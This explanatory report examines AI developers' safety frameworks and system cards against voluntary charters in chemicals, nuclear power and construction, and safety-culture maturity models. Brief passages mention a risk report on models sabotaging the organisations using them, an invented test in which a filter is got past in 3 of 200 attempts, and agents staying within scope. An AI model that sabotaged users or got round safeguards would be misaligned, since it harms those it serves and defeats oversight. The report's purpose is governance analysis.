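# Self-assessment, maturity models and public disclosure in AI developers' safety frameworks and system cards

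## What the documents are, and how to tell candid disclosure from ceremony

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents that explain which dangers they look for in those models, what their tests found, which safeguards they added and why they judged a model fit for release. Each company writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and grades the results, and outside readers largely depend on what it decides to publish.

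When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first safety policy in September 2023, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that a company which both tests and releases its models faces "a temptation to make the tests too easy". Anthropic's answer at the time was to require its board to approve every change to the policy. This guards against the company quietly rewriting the rules, but does little to stop it from making the tests too easy.

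### Five kinds of document

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Companies use different names for it, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most frameworks are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, includes a typical threshold in its comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology once it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

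A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. Some companies call it a model card. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* mentions the GPT-5 card, in which OpenAI gives results on whether the model follows the intended ranking of instructions.

A *risk report* is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose overall, across releases and internal use. Anthropic published a pilot in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the organisations using them, which it judged very low but above zero. A system card covers one release, whereas a risk report can also cover models that a company uses only internally.

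A *voluntary charter* is a set of safety commitments that companies in an industry sign without being legally required to. The main example in AI is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A *maturity model* is a scale for rating an organisation's practices, with levels running from ad hoc to continuously improving. The Capability Maturity Model, developed at Carnegie Mellon University for the US Department of Defense, has five levels for software suppliers. A supplier at the lowest level improvises on each project, while one at the highest level measures its work and keeps adjusting it.

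A reader has to judge frameworks and charters by whether the company keeps the promises in them, and system cards and risk reports by whether their findings are correct and complete.

### From a two-page card to a legal duty

The system card descends from the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages, because serious errors in commercial systems were coming to light only after release, often through the people they hurt. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers then showed how much worse such systems did on darker-skinned women. A model card would list the intended uses, the uses to avoid, and error rates broken down by group and by combinations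 of groups, such as age together with race.

Mitchell and colleagues also gave companies a lot of discretion over what to disclose. They accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary techniques. They hoped buyers would compare cards, which would give companies a reason to publish them. System cards leave developers the same discretion, but they now cover weapons, hacking and models that act on their own.

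AI developers began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish one, and credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a research group whose evaluation team later became METR. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, says that perhaps the company's most notable promise is to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeds its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

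Other developers followed, and Chan thinks Anthropic's example probably prompted them. Only a few companies had published frameworks before the Seoul commitments, in which sixteen companies agreed to do so. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories were missing from its list.

Legal duties came in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and a code of practice attached to the European Union's AI Act commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

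### Ceremonial compliance

Companies have published twelve frameworks, but publication doesn't show whether the frameworks govern what the companies do. Sociologists have studied whether formal documents govern practice in schools, hospitals and ordinary businesses since the 1970s.

An organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and procedures) can differ from what its staff do all day. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argued that many organisations adopt formal procedures because society has come to regard them as proper, rather than because they coordinate work, as was usually assumed. A firm with a safety department looks responsible, finds it easier to raise money and can answer a charge of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer. But standard procedures often fit badly with the actual work, so organisations keep the procedures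 on display and let the work proceed as practical needs dictate. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. It results in ceremonial compliance, where a firm has the form of a safety practice but the practice doesn't change the decisions it is meant to govern.

Their account also indicates that ceremony is more likely where results are hard to inspect. A buyer can inspect a car, and a court can rule it defective. It is much harder to tell from a high school graduate whether the school did its job, so people judge the school by its certificates and timetable. AI safety has something in common with both cases. Outsiders can test a released model for faults, as they can a car. But a safety framework is supposed to prevent catastrophe, and a year without one looks the same whether the framework worked, failed without causing harm, or was never needed.

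Candour puts an organisation at a disadvantage in such a setting. Meyer and Rowan point out that an organisation that ties its rules tightly to its work, and checks whether the two match, mostly produces a public record of its own inconsistency, which a company can avoid by saying little. They expect these organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, and say that boards, accrediting bodies and government agencies often go along because accepting credentials at face value is less trouble than checking them.

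None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith is "in no way fraudulent" and may even draw people into making their best efforts behind the scenes. *Faking it or muddling through* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that some gaps between policy and practice were deliberate, while others emerged when local units responded without coordination from the centre. Because gaps can arise unintentionally, a gap between an AI developer's framework and its conduct does not by itself establish bad faith, and the sincerity of its staff is weak evidence that no gap exists.

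An audit does not automatically close the gap. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing had become a ritual of verification. Auditors, he argued, increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and the organisation learns to produce whatever auditors can examine. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) quotes one sign he gave of this, the growth of special units whose job is to manage the audit. In that case the audit happens, but it is only loosely connected to the organisation's main purpose. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power answered his critics by describing more closely how these effects persist and change through the audit trail, the record that makes later checking possible.

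Power's audits differ from a policy that nobody follows. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 review by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, centers on this difference and distinguishes two gaps.

One gap lies between policy and practice. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and announcing a plan to buy back their own shares was an accepted way to do so. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* followed such plans over six years and found that some firms bought the shares, while others formally adopted a plan but left it largely symbolic. An AI developer would have the same gap if it promised to test every major model before release, then skipped the tests when a competitor launched early.

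The other gap is between means and ends. A hospital can follow its policy of sending every nurse on a hand-washing course without reducing infections, which is the policy's purpose. Chan gives an example from AI that comes close to this. In the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a model that writes and runs software, OpenAI discusses sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and avoiding actions that destroy data. Under OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, a model should also stay within an agreed scope and pause for approval where appropriate. The card has no clear evaluation of this broader behavior.

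Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends is now the more common and consequential of the two, because outside pressure has made it harder to ignore a policy altogether. They expect organisations with this gap to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. A young field learning to measure something difficult could show many of the same signs, so a long rulebook and frequent revisions prove little either way.

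ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, states more bluntly that voluntary, industry-led codes rarely bring meaningful accountability. This judgement rests partly on a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles. Those are mostly high-level statements of values, while a safety framework with thresholds and conditions for stopping makes more specific promises. The finding is a reason to be suspicious of safety frameworks, but it does not settle whether they bring accountability.

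### Four tests

The four questions below are a practical tool for reading a system card. No standard contains them, and none of the scholars above proposed them in this form.

1. Could the statement be shown to be false?
2. Does it include results that hurt the publisher?
3. Can someone outside the company check it?
4. Did it change a decision?

These two system card sentences are invented. The first is vague: "We carried out extensive testing for biological risk with leading experts and are confident that our robust safeguards keep the model within acceptable levels." The second is precise: "In a trial with 40 biology students, those using the model completed 31% more steps of a harmless stand-in protocol than those using only the internet; this exceeded the 25% limit we published in March, so we held the release for five weeks and added a filter, which an outside laboratory still got past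 in 3 of 200 attempts."

The vague sentence meets none of the criteria. No finding could refute it, because "extensive", "robust" and "acceptable" have no defined thresholds. It contains no bad news. It doesn't name the experts, so nobody can ask them. The company could have published the same words after a good result, a poor one or a very short test.

The precise sentence does much better. It would be false if the trial had 14 students, or if the March document put the limit at 35%. Both the 31% and the three successful attacks are unwelcome to the company. Anyone can look up the March limit, and the laboratory can confirm its own count, but readers have to take the company's word for the 31% unless it lets someone see the trial data. The release moved by five weeks.

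The first three questions are about candour, and the last is about ceremony. A company can do well on the first three and badly on the last, or the reverse. It might publish an unflattering result in full but still release the model on the planned date, or hold a model back for months but publish only a bland paragraph about it.

The questions can also mislead. A weak model may produce no alarming results and so give no reason to delay its release. In that case it is fairer to ask whether the company said beforehand which result would have stopped the release. Some details of a biological test would help an attacker, so a company may have a good reason to withhold what an outsider would need to judge the test. It can show those details to a few trusted people instead. Numbers can be precise but uninformative. Chan doubts that readers can always interpret the difference between 95% and 98%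 adherence to a rule. He also warns that companies pressed to prove they keep their promises may write vaguer ones or drop the hard ones, so a perfect record of compliance can be a bad sign.

The largest weakness of the four tests is that they don't check whether a trial measures the danger it is meant to measure. The imaginary trial could pass all four even if success at the stand-in protocol had almost nothing to do with the ability to make a weapon. Only someone who knows the field and can see how the company built the trial could notice this, so the terms on which outsiders get access matter a great deal.

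The parts of this arrangement follow a rough order. A company makes a promise, either alone in a framework or with its competitors in a charter. Someone supplies a scale for rating how well an organisation keeps such promises. The company assesses its own model, publishes a report, and may later disclose what went wrong. Outsiders check what they are allowed to see, and the law may penalise the company if it breaks its promise. Of these parts, the promise has the longest record outside AI. Chemical companies began signing safety charters in the 1980s, and researchers have since been able to compare the firms that signed with those that did not.

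## Whether voluntary charters changed conduct in other industries

The American chemical industry wrote its safety charter because the public no longer distinguished between chemical companies. In 1984 a gas release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the shares of other chemical companies fell too. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the proportion of people with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant told the companies apart.

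### How a charter is meant to work, and how it fails

A company in that position gains little by being careful on its own, because a competitor's accident will damage it anyway. Publishing its own record may not help either. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that one company's figures are of little use without its competitors' figures. Campaigners may even target the company that published, since it is the one they can scrutinise. So the companies have a reason to act together. They agree on a code, and each contributes to protecting their shared reputation.

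Members can put pressure on a laggard by embarrassing it in front of other chief executives, showing it how better-run firms do things and, as a last resort, expelling it. Scholars disagreed about whether embarrassment and good advice would be enough without the threat of expulsion.

Some companies will stay out of a charter and benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it, which economists call free-riding. Who joins can be a bigger problem. A company with a bad record has a lot to gain from membership, because it can tell a court or a journalist that it follows accepted practice. If nobody screens applicants, the charter attracts the companies it most needs to keep out, a problem known as adverse selection. A member that feels protected by the charter may also spend less on safety than it did before.

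Expulsion would deal with the poor performers, but trade associations are reluctant to use it because they depend on members' dues. A firm that dislikes the pressure can also resign. American competition law forbids joint boycotts and makes fines risky. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective-action problems of this kind in the chemical industry's charter five years after the charter began.

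### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted this charter as Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes listed activities that firms had to carry out but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox remark that a firm could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

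Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the association was slow to tighten this arrangement. At first it set no deadline, and only the consultant who added up the results knew how any single firm was doing. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to finish and began passing the names of laggards to a committee, which urged them to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance and circulate the ranking among them. King and Lenox quote a board member who called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association says it never expelled anyone.

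King and Lenox could test whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary charter, changed conduct because American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. Of those firms, 130 were members of Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.

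Large and well-known firms were more likely to join, as expected if they had the most reputation to lose. Firms that polluted more than was typical for their size and branch of industry were also more likely to join. Members then improved slightly more slowly than comparable non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. The model explained only about 7% of the variation in how much firms improved.

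After 1990, firms outside the charter improved about 11 percentage points a year faster than they had in the late 1980s, while members improved only about 2 points a year faster. King and Lenox suggest that the charter may have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members. If so, it improved the conduct of non-members more than that of members.

The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to make them better. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm as it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully. Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

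A further difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If the joiners were firms that would have struggled to cut pollution anyway, the charter would look less effective than it was. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for factors that push a firm to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining then costs the company less overall. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the charter, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Plants that came under the charter for reasons like this allow a fairer comparison with plants outside it.

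Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied the method to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

The exact size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The method assumes that plants in the same firm don't learn from each other. If Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, the comparison would be unreliable, although the two economists ran statistical checks on this assumption. Their earlier version, which used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, gave an increase of only 7–9%, and only in some calculations. But neither version found that members cut pollution more than other firms on average.

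The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the charter, the estimate was 0.66 per 100. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they put the industry's annual accident losses at $3 billion to $5 billion.

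A charter with self-assessment and no expulsions seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because firms wanted to prevent accidents anyway. An explosion wrecks a firm's own plant, injures its own workers and gets on the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people, and slowly. A firm that already wants a result can benefit from other members' advice even if nobody enforces the code.

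Nash also summarises a 1995 study in which researchers interviewed 16 mid-sized member companies. Some said Responsible Care had hardly changed what they did, while others had put a lot of money and senior managers' time into it. All 16 had begun to audit how safely their carriers handled chemicals, but it is easier for a firm to impose the code on a supplier than on itself.

### What outside certification added

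The association changed the system in 2002. That year the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, reported his results in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The association replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member also had to have an outside auditor certify its management system.

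Two studies found that adding third-party certification to the charter had no statistically significant effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. It compared emissions from members' plants before and after the change, using plants outside the charter to allow for the general trend. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants.

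The scope of the audits helps explain this. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), accredited firms audited headquarters and plants and renewed the certificates every three years, but they certified that a company had a system for setting goals and checking progress. A company could pass regardless of its emissions, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. There was also less left for the charter to change, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of what Responsible Care had originally involved, compared with 13% in 1988. And since accidents are rare, the studies could have missed a small benefit.

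The manufacturers demanded more of other companies than of themselves. Responsible Care required them to check on the distributors who sold their chemicals, and Nash reports that some of them weren't satisfied with certificates. A certificate could confirm that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading hazardous chemicals from trucks, but the manufacturers wanted to know how its workers actually unloaded the trucks, and 18 of them paid for inspections to find out.

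The distributors had their own, stricter charter, which made outside verification compulsory. Their association expelled three firms in 1995 for refusing to take part, and nine more for refusing the on-site audits it introduced in 1998, though it kept the names secret. Manufacturers could stop doing business with a distributor they didn't trust, so membership was worth keeping. Nash gives no measurements of whether the charter improved the distributors' safety, and says the question still needed study.

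### Inspections behind closed doors in nuclear power

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants to inspect and rate each nuclear plant. The ratings are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account. A poor rating therefore embarrasses a company and costs it money. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down.

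Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) tells the story of INPO. The companies were hostages because a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. King and Lenox report that Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and that he saw important differences between the nuclear and chemical industries. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation had reduced the competition between them, and INPO had what he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice shown its assessment to the Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

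Confidential ratings can produce more candour than public ones because inspectors learn about near misses and bad habits largely from the people who work at the plant. If the ratings were public, workers would know that anything they said might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Their managers would have reason to rehearse them before the visit and to dispute criticism after it. An inspector from another plant might also soften a verdict to spare a colleague public disgrace. Research on British construction, commissioned by the country's safety regulator, gives this some support. HSE's *BSR Culture Change Programme 2024-25 research* (2025) reports that limited insurance and liability cover may make people more reluctant to report poor practice.

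Confidentiality alone doesn't make anyone honest, though. Chemical firms' yearly self-assessments were also confidential at first, but each firm judged itself and no competitor saw the result. INPO's ratings come from inspectors who have walked around the plant. The executives who hear the ratings understand them and would suffer from an accident at another company's reactor. Because the ratings are confidential, the public still has to trust the whole process.

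It is hard to say how much INPO achieved by itself. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to join such a programme at the same time, which makes its effects difficult to identify. Rees's study can explain how the pressure on a badly run plant worked, but it can't separate INPO's effect from the regulator's. Because INPO depended on the regulator's threat, it may be impossible to separate the two fully.

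### Construction after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The reviews that followed found systemic failures across the building industry, and a group of companies and other organisations drew up the Building a Safer Future Charter in response. The Considerate Constructors Scheme's *What is the Building a Safer Future Charter?* sets out its five commitments. Members promise to:

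- work together to change the industry's culture;
- share safety information openly with residents, clients, contractors and public bodies;
- make safety a key factor in choosing whom to work with;
- put the voices and safety of residents, visitors and employees at the centre of decisions;
- set out clear responsibilities within the firm and with its partners.

None of these includes a number, a date or a result that would count as failure. Like the Responsible Care codes, they describe what a firm should do and let the firm decide how much is enough.

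A firm can join the Charter as a signatory or become a Champion, which involves a self-assessment, benchmarking and independent verification. The two tiers could help with adverse selection, because a careful builder can set itself apart from firms that have only signed. This works only if clients know the difference. If they don't, a firm with a poor record may get all the benefit it needs by signing and naming the Charter on its website.

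The Considerate Constructors Scheme set the Charter up as a separate non-profit body. The scheme's chief executive, Amanda Long, told Mann, a journalist at *Construction Management*, that the organisers intended to learn from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and to exceed its requirements for independent verification. Given the later studies of Responsible Care, much depends on how they exceed them. Confirming that a builder has a fire safety policy would repeat the chemical industry's audits, while opening up a wall to look for the fire barriers would be a different kind of check. Long also promised a portal where anyone could raise concerns about a building, which may prove more useful than a certificate because residents notice things that an auditor on a short visit would miss.

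HSE's research indicates how much the Charter has to overcome. The agency that carried it out reviewed 19 documents, interviewed 13 experts and held 24 group discussions between July 2024 and March 2025. Participants described a fragmented industry, where low-cost tendering can force contractors to cut corners and fear of liability keeps firms from working together. Those most aware of the need for change tended to believe they were already acting on it and could name others who ought to do more, which is worrying for any plan to rely on self-assessment.

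That research is about the industry's culture in general and doesn't compare the Charter's signatories with other firms. Finding out whether the Charter changed anything would require, for example, counting fire safety defects in buildings by signatories and in buildings by similar firms that never signed.

### Conditions for a charter that changes conduct

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes tend to face an outside threat, check compliance impartially, and give members a forum where they can revise the rules. The evidence for these features is uneven.

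Individual cases best support the idea that charters change conduct when there is an outside threat. INPO faced pressure from a regulator and the distributors from their customers, while early Responsible Care faced no direct pressure from either. But these are case studies, and the industries differed in other ways too. Nuclear power, for example, had few companies and limited competition. The twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments are also a small group, but they compete hard, so the nuclear example may overstate how likely their commitments are to change conduct.

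Some statistical evidence suggests that the threat of expulsion discourages dirtier firms from joining voluntary programmes. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. The programmes with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the dirtier firms. But four programmes is a very small sample, and Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation. The comparison is also about which firms joined, so it doesn't show whether membership made them cleaner.

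The studies of 2018 and 2019 tested impartial checks more directly and found no effect from Responsible Care's outside audits. Those audits followed King's work with Lenox, and King says a federal report credited that work with a direct role in helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The studies tested audits of management systems, so they leave open whether inspections of the plants themselves would have done better, though INPO's record suggests they might.

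The chemical industry's association held thousands of meetings a year, but its members cut pollution no faster than non-members. The meetings may have done more to reduce accidents, where members had their own reasons to pay attention.

King's list leaves out those reasons, and they may matter as much as anything on it. The contrast between accidents and pollution rests on large samples, but it comes from one pair of researchers, and their two estimates for accidents differ by more than a factor of four. If the contrast holds for AI, a voluntary charter should be most effective against failures that hurt the developer, such as a model damaging the company's own systems, and least effective where caution would delay a release and the harm would fall on other people.

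All of this evidence depends on mandatory reporting. The law required both members and non-members of Responsible Care to report their releases of the same chemicals to the same agency, so outsiders could discover that members were cutting pollution no faster than other firms. King and Lenox doubted that anyone could repeat their study in most other industries. AI developers largely decide for themselves what to measure and publish, so a similar failure among the companies that signed the AI commitments would be much harder to detect.

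## How maturity models score organisations, and how self-scores compare with independent ones

Members of Responsible Care reported every year how far they had implemented its codes, but each firm decided for itself what counted as progress. A maturity model puts such judgements on a common scale, because each level has a written description and the assessor picks the level whose description fits best.

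### From software suppliers to safety culture

Goncalves Filho and Waterson, in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture*, trace maturity models to Philip Crosby, who proposed in 1979 that companies go through five stages in learning to manage quality: uncertainty, awakening, enlightenment, wisdom and certainty. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a version for software, because the federal government wanted a way to assess its software contractors.

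The result was the Capability Maturity Model, which Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) set out in full in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*. The model has five levels. A supplier at the first level improvises, and one at the second has enough basic project management to repeat its earlier successes. At the third level it has a documented standard process that all its projects follow in some form. At the fourth it measures that process and its products in detail, and at the fifth it constantly improves. Moving from the first level to the fifth could take ten years or more.

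The institute released a questionnaire in 1987 to give suppliers a simple way to find their weaknesses. Paulk and colleagues complain that people too often treated the questionnaire as the maturity model itself.

Two groups then adapted the five levels to safety culture, roughly the shared beliefs and habits that determine how seriously people at a workplace take safety. Mark Fleming based his version on the software model, in a project that the British safety regulator and the oil industry paid for. Dianne Parker, Matthew Lawrie and Patrick Hudson started from the work of Ron Westrum, who had sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a pathological organisation, people hide information and punish whoever brings bad news. In a bureaucratic one, they tolerate that person but may ignore the news, and in a generative one, they look for bad news. Hudson renamed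 the middle type "calculative" and added a level on either side of it, and the three wrote descriptions of all five levels from interviews with oil industry employees.

| Level | Software model | Fleming | Parker, Lawrie and Hudson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Emerging | Pathological |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managing | Reactive |
| 3 | Defined | Involving | Calculative |
| 4 | Managed | Cooperating | Proactive |
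| 5 | Optimising | Continually improving | Generative |

Safety maturity models grade something harder to observe. An assessor can check whether a software supplier records its schedules and costs, but one of the ten elements in Fleming's model is trust between managers and front-line staff, which leaves no such record.

### One assessment from start to finish

In late 2000 the oil company BP became the first to use a workshop version of Fleming's model, at Dalmeny, a site on the Forth estuary in Scotland that loads crude oil onto tankers. *Towards a Mature Safety Culture* (Lardner, Fleming and Joyner, 2001) describes the process. Dalmeny had a fairly good safety record, but unsafe behaviour had been the main cause of two recent incidents. That made it suitable, because the model is only for workplaces that already comply with safety law and have an adequate safety management system, and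 where technical failures don't cause most accidents.

An assessment starts from the descriptors, which are short descriptions of each level. The *Safety Culture ToolKit* from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, includes descriptors for Fleming's model. At the lowest level, people regard many accidents as unavoidable and see safety as mainly the safety department's job. At the next level, senior managers get involved only if accidents increase, and are then likely to punish someone.

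At Dalmeny, consultants gathered the evidence in two-hour workshops with each main group of workers, including managers, shift teams, fitters, marine crews and contractors. About 75 people took part, three quarters of the workforce. They placed most of the ten elements at level 3, moving towards level 4, but the craft and marine teams gave lower ratings than the other groups.

The managers then spent half a day comparing the groups' ratings and choosing what to do. Staff had told them that the site had no effective, easy way to report near misses, and that nothing seemed to happen when someone raised a safety problem. Three months later, the staff had set up their own reporting system and were filing about three near-miss reports a day, some about unsafe conditions that had existed for years. Anyone judging the site by its number of reports would have concluded that it had become more dangerous.

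This is encouraging, but the three authors all had an interest in a good result. Lardner worked for the consultancy that owns the model's trademark, Fleming had developed the model, and Joyner managed the site and carried out the three-month review himself. Three months is also too short to see a change in accidents at one terminal.

Appraisals under the software model check documents as well as opinions. A trained team sends the supplier a questionnaire, uses the answers to identify areas to investigate, then visits to interview people and read documents. The team then produces a list of strengths and weaknesses and a profile showing where the supplier has and hasn't met the model's goals.

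In an appraisal called an *assessment*, the supplier wants to improve, so the team works with its staff to find problems. In an *evaluation*, a customer is choosing a contractor or setting a fee, so the team works more like auditors and wants a documented trail. Paulk and colleagues write that this difference changes how the team conducts interviews and what information it gathers. An engineer who talks freely about a chaotic project in an assessment could lose the company a contract by doing so in an evaluation. The scope can also differ, as one team might look at a whole division and another at a single product line. Two honest teams can therefore give the same company different results, so a gap between a self-score and an outside score doesn't prove that someone cheated.

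Self-scores also depend on who inside the company does the rating. According to the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry*, research consistently finds that senior executives think their organisation's safety culture is stronger than middle managers and front-line employees do. A self-assessment that only a few executives fill in will therefore tend to give high scores, even if they all answer sincerely. Dalmeny at least asked most of the workforce and kept each group's answers separate.

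### What an average hides

A single number leaves out some of the detail in a profile. The example below rates two invented chemical firms from 1 to 5 in five areas.

| Area | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | 3 | 5 |
| Written procedures | 3 | 4 |
| Training | 3 | 4 |
| Alarm maintenance | 3 | 1 |
| Valve maintenance | 3 | 1 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** |

Suppose that each firm has a tank that overflows in an emergency only if the alarm and the shut-off valve both fail. Equipment maintained at level 3 fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and equipment maintained at level 1 fails once in 10. If the two failures are independent, Firm A's tank overflows once in 10,000 emergencies (1/100 × 1/100) and Firm B's once in 100 (1/10 × 1/10). The firms have the same average score, but Firm B's tank is a hundred times as likely to overflow. Firm B's committed managers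 and good training offset its poor maintenance in the average, but they would not prevent the overflow if the alarm and valve failed.

Averaging would also be a problem even if every area mattered equally, because the levels are ordinal. They rank organisations without measuring how far apart they are, and the descriptors don't establish that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The five levels could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, in which case Firm A would average 4 and Firm B 3.6. If they were numbered 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, Firm A would average 3 and Firm B 4.6. Both numberings keep the levels in the same order, but they change which firm has the higher average. Reporting a profile avoids this problem, as does a rule that a firm is only as mature as its weakest critical area.

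Organisations can also satisfy some descriptors with paperwork. In one practice from the software model, a supplier estimates the size of its software "according to a documented procedure". A supplier can follow such a procedure and still estimate badly. Paulk and colleagues anticipated this and wanted assessors to judge whether the procedure was reasonable, for example whether it drew on data from past projects. Someone assessing their own company might only check that the document exists.

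Descriptors based on results cause a different problem. In the RSSB toolkit, one sign of the second-lowest level is an accident rate near the industry average. If researchers later found that firms at higher levels had fewer accidents, this would partly be because assessors had used accident figures to choose the level.

### How few studies tested the scales

A scale is reliable if two teams rating the same organisation would reach about the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The most useful test of a safety scale's validity would be whether organisations with higher ratings later have fewer accidents.

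Goncalves Filho and Waterson looked for tests of reliability and validity in 41 publications on safety-culture maturity models from January 2000 to January 2017. Of these, 33 mainly developed or adapted a model, four applied one, two set out to validate a model, and two set out to test a model's reliability. Eleven included some test of reliability. Fourteen checked validity in fairly undemanding ways, such as asking employees whether the model's components matched safety at their workplace. Only one reported on reliability and all four types of validity the reviewers looked for, while 18 (44%) reported no test of either.

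Even the figure of eleven may be too high. One common test of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, measures whether people's answers to related questions correlate. A questionnaire can score well on it even if a second team visiting the same site would choose a different level.

The review covers only published work in English, and Goncalves Filho and Waterson suspect that companies use these models far more than the literature shows. They conclude that the studies don't firmly establish whether the models are reliable. They also cite a comparison by Stian Antonsen, in which a survey and qualitative research produced dramatically different descriptions of the safety culture on one Norwegian oil and gas platform.

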